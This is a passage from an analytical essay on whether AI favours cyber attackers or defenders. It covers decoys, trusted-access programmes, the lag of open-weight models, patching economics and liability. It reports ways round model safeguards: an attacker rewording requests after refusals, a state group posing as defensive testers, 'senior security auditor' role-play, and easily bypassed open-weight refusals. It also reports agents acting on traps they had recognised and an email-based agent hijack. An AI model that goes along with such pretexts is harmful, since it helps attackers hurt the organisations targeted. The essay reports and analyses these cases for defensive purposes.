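*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents (2026)* goes further by using AI to plan the defence. Before an application is released, a model reads its source code and plans decoys to suit it. When a visitor's behaviour confirms an attack, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where the exploit may succeed without doing any harm. Planning decoys this way requires the source code, so software makers and those who run their own software would benefit most. The paper also cites research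 in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised.

Attackers will adapt to decoys. *Rouxii* is about building attacking agents that recognize the signs of common ones. This should weaken standard products more than decoys made for one network, which AI makes easier to produce. If both sides have the same model, though, the attacker can ask it whether a server looks like a decoy it would generate.

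### What operators don't control

The first premise depends on operators knowing what is on their network. In a 2024 test, CISA's red team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server. The shell was left over from another party's security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024). AI can help find such leftovers, but only on machines that it can reach or that somebody has told it about.

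Organisations do not always fix the weaknesses they know about. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) notes that one organisation's leaders had put off dealing with a vulnerability that their own security team had identified. If an AI model had reported the problem again, they would probably still have put it off.

Other organisations also control some of the systems through which an attacker can reach a defender's network. In another test (CISA, 2024), the red team took over a federal agency's Windows network and used its trusted connections to enter an outside partner's systems. The partner had approved the link that the intruders used. A hospital faces the same risk with every supplier that can log in remotely to maintain equipment. It can restrict the supplier's access, but it can't change the layout of the supplier's network.

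Old equipment may also be expensive to disconnect from the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is a joint warning with six other US government bodies about attacks on internet-connected industrial controllers. A water company could disconnect such a device without buying any software. But it may have connected the device so that one engineer can look after twenty sites, and might have to hire more engineers if it removed the connection.

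Most restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A rule that holds large file transfers for approval also delays a surgeon's scans. Operators often make exceptions after complaints, and an intruder can use those exceptions.

### Responses that attackers can provoke

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that an automatic response can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Unlike an attacker's AI, a defender's AI acts on live systems that it must not break, and it often can't tell whether it has succeeded. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which means defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

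Attackers can deliberately trigger automatic defences against legitimate users and machines. If a system locks accounts after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the usernames can lock out the staff. If a hospital's AI isolates any machine that appears to attack others, an intruder can try to get the image archive isolated by making it look like the source of an attack. The router mistake in Zero Energy let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network. An automatic defence that blocked the apparent senders could have disconnected uninvolved machines without stopping the attacker.

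Chismon's objection is weaker for small, reversible actions. The NCSC suggests judging an automatic response by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting off a receptionist's laptop for 15 minutes does well on all five, while shutting down the image archive does badly on most. Ghifiardi's system took a similarly limited action, blocking only the client that had triggered the alarm for 15 minutes. In one test on Google's cloud, it refused a simulated attacker's request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

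The NCSC is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Chismon says organisations can't yet rely on AI agents for defence and should keep improving their security by conventional means.

Touching a decoy is weaker evidence of an attack when AI agents do ordinary work on the network. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but fetched the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there, and was blocked.

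Attackers can also get into a network through an agent. If a hospital gives one agent permission to read incoming email, search patient records and order equipment repairs, an attacker who misleads it with a carefully worded email may be able to act in all three systems without breaking into any of them. Like the administrator's password in the example of the five barriers, the agent connects systems that the hospital had meant to keep apart. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC advises organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs, because the possible damage grows with its independence and access.

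## Getting stronger AI models before attackers do

An operator keeps control of its network whichever AI models attackers have. A head start on the models themselves is only an access advantage, since it depends on whom developers choose to serve first. The case for it is that even a short lead can do lasting good:

1. Developers can tell defenders from attackers and give the stronger model only to defenders.
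2. Attackers have no comparable model in the meantime.
3. Defenders find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before the lead ends.
4. Attackers who later get an equal model therefore find fewer flaws they can use.

Developers try to give defenders a lead over attackers through trusted access programmes, which let vetted defenders use models, or less restricted versions of models, that are not available to the public.

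### Project Glasswing and its successor

Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic expected similar abilities to reach less careful developers before long and wanted critical software repaired first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

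About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group added the power, water, healthcare and hardware sectors, and that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing had reached fewer than one in 500 of them.

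Access then widened quickly. In August Anthropic offered the newer Mythos 5 through security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to applicants and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms:

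| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious programs, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
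| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to one. By October, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply for access and might get an answer in two days.

Anthropic checks who the applicants are, what work they do and how well they protect their access. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm needs evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys that connect their programs to the model at least every seven days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

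Approved users normally must let Anthropic keep data on their activity, and its staff can review whatever automated systems flag. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, such as extortion and attacks that knock services offline, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security provider needs separate approval for each service it offers. If the provider's staff run the model for a customer, the customer may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

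### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. It recommends Blue for most security teams and reserves Red for work such as penetration testing and writing exploits.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
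| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | With separate approval |

To get access, individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still get the usual refusals unless Daybreak is switched on for the request. OpenAI doesn't exempt them from data retention by default. They can't pass their access on to customers, and OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

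OpenAI illustrates the difference trusted access makes with a request to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit used to build many websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help find vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit for it, which a defender could use to check that a fix works. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* likewise describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as less restrictive than the standard model but no smarter.

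Glasswing originally gave its members a model that nobody else had. Much of Daybreak instead gives defenders fewer refusals from models that anyone can pay to use. Defenders lose that advantage as soon as an attacker can get past the ordinary version's refusals. Blue users don't have even that advantage with the strongest OpenAI models, because they get the same safeguards as everyone else.

### Telling defenders from attackers

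A request to test a server for weaknesses looks the same whether or not the sender owns it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was an authorised tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. The security firm that studied his files thought he lacked much of the skill that the models supplied.

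Experienced groups have used the same trick. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent by presenting the attacks as defensive testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Google saw another group linked to China tell Gemini to act as a "senior security auditor", according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

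These attackers used models that were available to ordinary customers. Trusted access programmes vet the person as well as the request, and *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this to the identity checks that banks must make before opening an account. Such checks would make an attacker easier to trace and ban. But they can't show what an applicant intends to do, and an honest company may employ a tester who misuses its access.

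The checks on applicants can also let attackers in and keep genuine defenders out. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and ten of them are fronts for attackers. If the checks stop 90% of the fronts and wrongly reject 5% of the genuine applicants, one front gets in and about 500 defenders stay out. Stricter checks might stop the last front, but they would probably reject more defenders too.

Genuine members can lose control of their access too. If each has a 1% chance of this in a year, the chance that it happens to at least one is about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. This is a practical worry, as The AI Track mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. As long as the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can limit the damage by closing the account, but that would not stop somebody who had stolen the model itself.

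Safeguards also hinder the defenders they are meant to help. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users. An attacker running an open-weight model can remove its refusals. In an urgent investigation, a defender with a stronger model that refuses some requests may therefore be worse off than an attacker with a weaker one.

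### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers can always use open-weight models, so the time these models take to catch up with the best closed models is a rough measure of defenders' lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) paired two open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

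| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Like Claude Opus 4.6: 4 months behind | Like Claude Opus 4.5: almost 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Like Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months behind | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The short tasks ranged from ones for people with little security experience to ones for experts, and covered skills such as finding flaws and taking programs apart. Models had five attempts at each task. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall on the network because it can't stick to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

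AISI puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the request was repeated a few times.

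In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer estimate for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the lag on the general index at about four months, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general capability.

Epoch's figure is probably at the top of AISI's range partly because closed models made a jump in between. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April, and AISI warned that its July result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match them. Around a jump like this, a small difference in skill can make a large difference to the measured lag. Suppose closed models improve a little in February and a lot in April. An open-weight model released in August would be four months behind if it just reached the April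 level, but six months behind if it fell just short. The two organisations also used different tests.

Anthropic's tests, reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly reached Mythos Preview's April level in writing exploits. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 100 tasks on other open-source programs, it took full control in 4%, against 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6.

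Weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the same engine. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Closed models may therefore have stayed well ahead even as GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. But that lead does not help users with an unrepaired flaw once attackers have a model good enough to find and exploit it.

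### What smaller models could already find

Some people doubt that Mythos Preview gave its users much of a lead. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small or cheap models. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws.

The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had found and exploited by itself. Fort extracted the faulty function, explained how data from the network reached it, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One model worked out the whole problem, several worked out part of it, and one described the code as robust.

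The usual objection, which *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raises, is that Fort had done the hard part by choosing which functions to show the models. Recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a search without hints.

Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They had found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. At those rates, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, would find the faulty function but also wrongly report about 6,700 others. The false alarm rate in a real program would probably be lower, since most functions look less suspicious than one that recently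 contained a serious flaw.

Fort replies that other software can choose which code a model reads and test the suspected flaws, and that cheap models cost little enough to run on all of the code. AISLE's system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL. That is a strong record, but the system used many models, including Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that small models are enough.

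A fair comparison would keep the surrounding system the same and change only the model. The Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to this, and GPT-6 Sol found at least six times as many flaws in it as any of the open-weight models. A system as specialised as AISLE's might narrow the gap, but the model clearly matters when nobody has selected the passage of code for it to examine.

Mythos Preview stood out most at writing exploits. Its FreeBSD exploit was too large to send at once, so the model sent it in 15 parts. None of Fort's models suggested this, though several suggested other ways around the problem, which Fort didn't test. Researchers at Epoch AI similarly concluded in June that the jump in writing exploits was real and large, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They found the gain in discovering flaws unclear, because Glasswing's partners had also started spending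 far more on the search. The same doubt applies to the surge in disclosures that Mosk found among firms with access.

If Fort is right, early access matters less to defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws and can do much of that with cheaper models. But defenders would then lose little if the model were held back, and attackers would go longer without the more dangerous skill.

In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit and said it was highly confident that criminals had used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit. According to The Next Web, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool by using a logic error, a kind of flaw that fuzzing tends to miss. The code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style comments, both typical of language models. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. They had planned to attack many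 targets at once, but Google found the flaw before they did, and the tool's maker fixed it. Mythos Preview had been in limited release for about a month, so criminals could evidently do some of this work with other models.

### Six months of work in a five-month lead

Suppose a defender spends one month looking for flaws, makers take up to three more to fix them, and users take another one or two to install the fixes. This takes up to five or six months in total, while the lag measured by AISI and Epoch AI is four to seven months.

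| Length of the lead | Flaws found in the first month |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Makers are only just releasing the last fixes |
| 5 months | Users have installed them if they take one month, but not if they take two |
| 6 months | Users have installed them |
| 7 months | Users have installed them, with at least a month to spare |

Fixing a flaw and installing the fix can take up to four or five months, so a defender with a seven-month lead has to find the flaw within the first two or three months to be sure of finishing in time. With a four-month lead, a repair that slow would finish just in time at best, even if the flaw were found on the first day. A software maker like Mozilla, which can ship a new version within weeks, is in a much better position. If fixing and installing take one month, a four-month lead leaves three months to find flaws.

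Defenders had little time in practice. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little under five months after the announcement of Glasswing. The first partners had that long to prepare, and some had already used the model for a few weeks before the announcement. The group that joined in June had less than three months. On the schedule above, its members would have found their flaws in time, but many fixes would not have been ready. Actual repairs have often been slower than on that schedule. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

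A published fix can help attackers target users who haven't installed it, because GLM-5.3 can turn the fix into an exploit for about $1,000. Attackers still need time to catch up after a model's weights are released, because they have to obtain suitable computers, build tools around the model and search for flaws themselves. This gives slower users a little more time.

Each new model can also renew the defenders' lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since April, and if open-weight models stay about six months behind, defenders with early access could stay six months ahead. Each new model would probably uncover another batch of old flaws, which defenders would again have limited time to fix. The advantage would last only as long as closed developers stayed ahead and kept sharing their models with defenders, and enough people were available to install the fixes. Anthropic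 hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, but early access could provide one only if the lead kept being renewed indefinitely or few flaws were left to find.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a lead by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was hardly behind in this skill, so a single figure for the lag of open-weight models can hide how much it varies by skill.

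*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. It also reports that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect only the version on Z.ai's own computers. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after publishing them.

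GLM-5.3's trained refusals are part of its weights, but they are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that argues for strong safeguards, but AISI had also found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models were easy to bypass. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

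Two weeks is less than a tenth of the five or six months in the example. That is enough time for partners to run some scans and report the worst results, but not for most users to install a fix. Z.ai's other measures may do more over time. The company had used its models to find more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

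### When a government withdraws access

Early access depends on governments as well as developers. In May, The Next Web reported that the US government had blocked an expansion of access to Mythos and that no EU government had the model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

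*Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that the trigger for the order was a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their full hacking abilities. If so, the concern was about attackers, but the order also cut off defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos. Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

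The interruption lasted 19 days for Fable's users. An interruption that long would use up about an eighth of a lead of just under five months. Defenders would lose that time, while an attacker with a downloaded model could carry on as before.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the longer-term effect will be on trust. A French hospital or a British bank can't safely build its defence around a model that another government may switch off overnight. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep an open-weight model in reserve, which would be some months behind but would work during a dispute. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model. China could also restrict future models, though it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

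### Restricted or open release

The first argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues argue that Glasswing's members used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had similar models. AISI adds that a developer who hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and ban users. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these options, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later.

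The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about how fast attackers and defenders can move. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

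Supporters of open release point out that defenders can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their own systems, and that nobody can take it away or change it without their consent. Fort worries that restriction puts an important defensive tool under one company's control and discourages other organisations from using the models they already have. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* questions whether safety was Anthropic's only motive for restricting Mythos Preview. The model was expensive to run, Anthropic seemed to lack the resources for a general release, and hints of a dangerous secret model could raise the company's value. These points, even if true, would not reduce the danger.

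Uren goes further, calling efforts to keep such models from attackers an unwinnable battle. Ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and Uren wants governments to prepare for everyone having the equivalent of Mythos on a desktop computer. The argument is persuasive about the long run, but a restriction that is bound to fail can still be useful if it delays attackers by five months and makers and operators use that time for repairs.

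GLM-5.3 is an early test of what happens when the restriction ends. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world more or less fine. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month with little sign of new harm. A run of critical vulnerabilities followed, including PHP2Shell, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

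Neither the quiet September nor the bad October settles the matter. A month gives attackers little time to build tools and pick targets, and many intrusions are discovered only much later. Many of October's disclosures may equally have come from defenders using AI to search for flaws, and nobody has shown that attackers used an open-weight model to find PHP2Shell.

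## Spreading the cost of defence over many users

A maker whose program has millions of users can pay for models, engineers and repeated searches that almost none of those users could afford alone. The argument that this helps defenders has three steps:

1. The cost of finding and fixing a program's flaws depends mostly on the program, and hardly at all on how many people use it.
2. Everyone who installs the fixes benefits from them.
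3. The more users a program has, the less its defence costs per user, so the maker of a popular program can use AI far more thoroughly than a single customer could.

This advantage is structural because it comes from having many users and would remain even if attackers had the same models. But attackers can also spread their costs over many victims.

### One cent or $1,000

Suppose it costs $1 million to scan a program with AI, check the findings and repair the flaws. That is one cent per user for a program with 100 million users, but $1,000 per user for a program with 1,000, which may be more than each of them paid for it. Niche programs often have less code, but rarely in proportion to their smaller number of users, so the cost per user is usually still higher.

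A cost of one cent per user is realistic for popular software. If each of Mozilla's 423 Firefox fixes in April 2026 cost $5,000 in staff time and computing, the month's work cost about $2.1 million, or about one cent for each of the browser's roughly 200 million users.

The cost of installing fixes, however, grows with the number of users. If 100,000 organisations each spend $500 testing and installing an update, they spend $50 million in total, 50 times what the maker spent in the example. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft told customers to expect larger monthly releases and more urgent updates between them, and asked them to reconsider how quickly they patch. Microsoft's cloud customers often don't have to do anything. Chrome is in between, since it downloads updates automatically but applies them only when the user restarts it. According to Google's *Stronger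 with every update* (2026), assessing, fixing, testing and releasing takes one to two days, so the wait for a restart can be a significant part of the delay. Google is working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

### What an AI scan costs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of searching two heavily tested open-source programs. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a third figure, from the company Contrast Security.

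| Program | Cost of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw that lets outsiders crash machines, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, a video library | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | A 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones |
| A program with 2 million lines of code | About $315 | Findings that cost about $128,000 to triage |

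The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the 1,000 runs would find it.

In Contrast's example, sorting the findings cost about 400 times as much as producing them. Contrast sells protection for applications while they run, an alternative to repairing the code, so it has a reason to stress this cost. Checking can be much cheaper when a tool can confirm the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real, which they credit to a tool that detects memory errors. Many flaws in business software, such as a faulty rule about who may see a record, don't cause memory errors, so such a tool can't detect them.

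One scan also isn't enough. Contrast's three AI scanners agreed on only 5% of their findings in the same code, and one scanner run three times reproduced only 17% of its own. False alarms probably explain some of the disagreement. But a software maker that wants to find most of the real flaws has to repeat the search, as Google does with Chrome, and each repeat produces more findings to check.

Large software makers also have more reason to automate the checking of bug reports. Each report about Chrome used to take a person between five minutes and half an hour to assess, sometimes longer. Google's new system discards duplicates, reproduces the bug, rates it and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month. A maker that gets ten reports a month would save about five hours and could hardly justify building such a system. Borrowing another maker's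 system would only partly help, since much of what Mozilla built was specific to Firefox.

### What large makers have fixed

The largest software makers have fixed far more flaws since they began using these tools. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* puts the 2026 total at over 1,800 by late July. ProPublica reports that Microsoft released more than 200 patches in June and more than 600 on 14 July, each a record at the time. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

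Microsoft has also built its own scanner, MDASH, which combines several models. *Beyond the benchmark* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how the teams behind Windows, Azure and Microsoft's login systems use MDASH, and lists ten flaws the scanner found that Microsoft fixed in June. Two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Neither Google's report nor Microsoft's gives the cost of this work, so the cost per user is an estimate. As with Firefox, the number of fixes doesn't show how much safer users are.

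### Attackers have economies of scale too

An exploit for the popular program also reaches 100 million users. Suppose it costs $10,000 to build and each victim is worth $1 to the attacker. The attacker breaks even after 10,000 victims, or 0.01% of the users. A $10,000 exploit for the program with 1,000 users would lose money even if it worked on all of them. Real exploits can cost less. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in under a day for less than $2,000.

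The number of users therefore doesn't give either side an advantage by itself. In the example, defence costs 100 times as much as the exploit whether the program has 1,000 users or 100 million. The outcome depends on how many users the attacker reaches before those users have the fix.

Having many users does help with noticing attacks. Suppose one victim in 100,000 notices an attack and reports it. An attacker targeting the popular program would then reach about 100,000 people on average, or 0.1% of its users, before the first report, and the maker could start protecting the rest. If the attacker reached all 1,000 users of the niche program, there would be a 99% chance that nobody reported it. Lohn counts defenders' greater numbers among their advantages and adds that they form a large market, in which security companies compete and can spread the cost of new products.

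Using an exploit widely therefore tends to shorten its useful life. A panellist quoted by Golden Gate Institute describes ransomware groups rushing to use each cheap new exploit, then running out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. An attacker who wants to keep an exploit secret has to use it sparingly, and so loses much of the benefit of scale.

The maker still needs time to investigate a report and prepare a fix, and users need time to install it. Suppose an attacker tries the exploit on 100,000 new users of the popular program every day, and it works on everyone who hasn't installed the fix.

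| Time until the fix is released | Time in which half of the remaining users update | Users compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 days | 11.4 million |
| 100 days | 2 days | 10.3 million |
| 10 days | 10 days | 2.4 million |
| 10 days | 2 days | 1.3 million |

Releasing the fix 90 days sooner spares 9 million users, while the faster updates spare about 1.2 million. The number of flaws left also matters, because an attacker with five such exploits could use them one after another and compromise up to five times as many people.

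If the attacker hits everyone on the first day, neither quick fixes nor quick updates help. Only removing the flaw beforehand does.

### Leverage across the whole internet

Healey argues that defenders can't win by matching attackers dollar for dollar, and that each dollar of defence has to defeat hundreds, thousands or even millions of dollars of attack. He wants defenders to copy the way attackers reach many targets at once, as in the SolarWinds case, where a single intrusion directly affected 18,000 companies. His examples include Windows Update, which delivers a repair to every user, and end-to-end encryption, which protects messages without any effort by the senders. He also recommends software bills of materials, which list the components inside each program so that operators can tell where they are running a flawed component. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the aim as the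 most defensive advantage at the lowest cost and the widest scale.

Using AI to repair shared components spreads the cost of defence over many users. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, so a $10,000 search for flaws in it can help a vast number of people. But every product that contains a component also has to adopt the repaired version. Chrome relies on more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form, and Google is only now moving all of them to automatic updates.

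Earlier improvements in software did not protect everyone equally. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite data from the security company Veracode showing that the share of applications free of the ten most critical types of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. Yet figures from Cyentia, a research firm, show that since 2008 small businesses have become twice as likely to suffer a security incident, while the largest companies have become a third less likely. The incident figures cover only reported cases, nearly all from before AI could do this work, but they suggest that better software isn't enough for small companies, which often lack the staff to run it securely.

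### Makers don't bear most of the harm

A maker that can afford better security may still have no reason to pay for it. Suppose the $1 million effort would prevent $5 million of harm to users, but the flaws would cost the maker only $200,000 in lost sales. The effort would be worth it for users, but the maker would lose $800,000 by paying for it. The maker would gain only if the flaws cost it more than $1 million, a fifth of the harm to users.

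Healey and Jain repeat a 2003 complaint that companies face no real consequences for making bad software, and consider it as true as ever. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company treats fixing flaws as a cost and new products as a source of profit, and so is reluctant to assign its best engineers to security patches. In April alone, Mythos Preview found 231 critical or important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. Staff planned to fix the critical ones first, turn to the important ones in August, and leave about 300 moderate bugs until later. An adviser to Anthropic warned that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

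Microsoft replied that security is its top priority, that it has invested heavily in people and AI to handle the reports, and that it has long considered how flaws might combine. The record releases in June and July support its claim to be working hard on the problem. Makers have some reasons to invest in security without legal pressure. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says that finding even one difficult bug is unusually valuable because the company's products serve billions of users. But a maker whose customers can't easily switch has less to fear from a poor reputation.

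Under liability rules, makers would pay for more of the harm. If the maker in the example had to compensate users in full, it would save money by spending $1 million to avoid $5 million in claims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by treating software as a product, and it can hold makers liable for failing to supply security updates. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. However, it compensates only individuals, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of a shutdown.

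Liability can also discourage makers from scanning for flaws. If courts punish makers mainly for flaws they knew about and didn't fix, a maker with few engineers may prefer not to look. A rule that also required a reasonable search, and gave makers credit for it, would avoid this.

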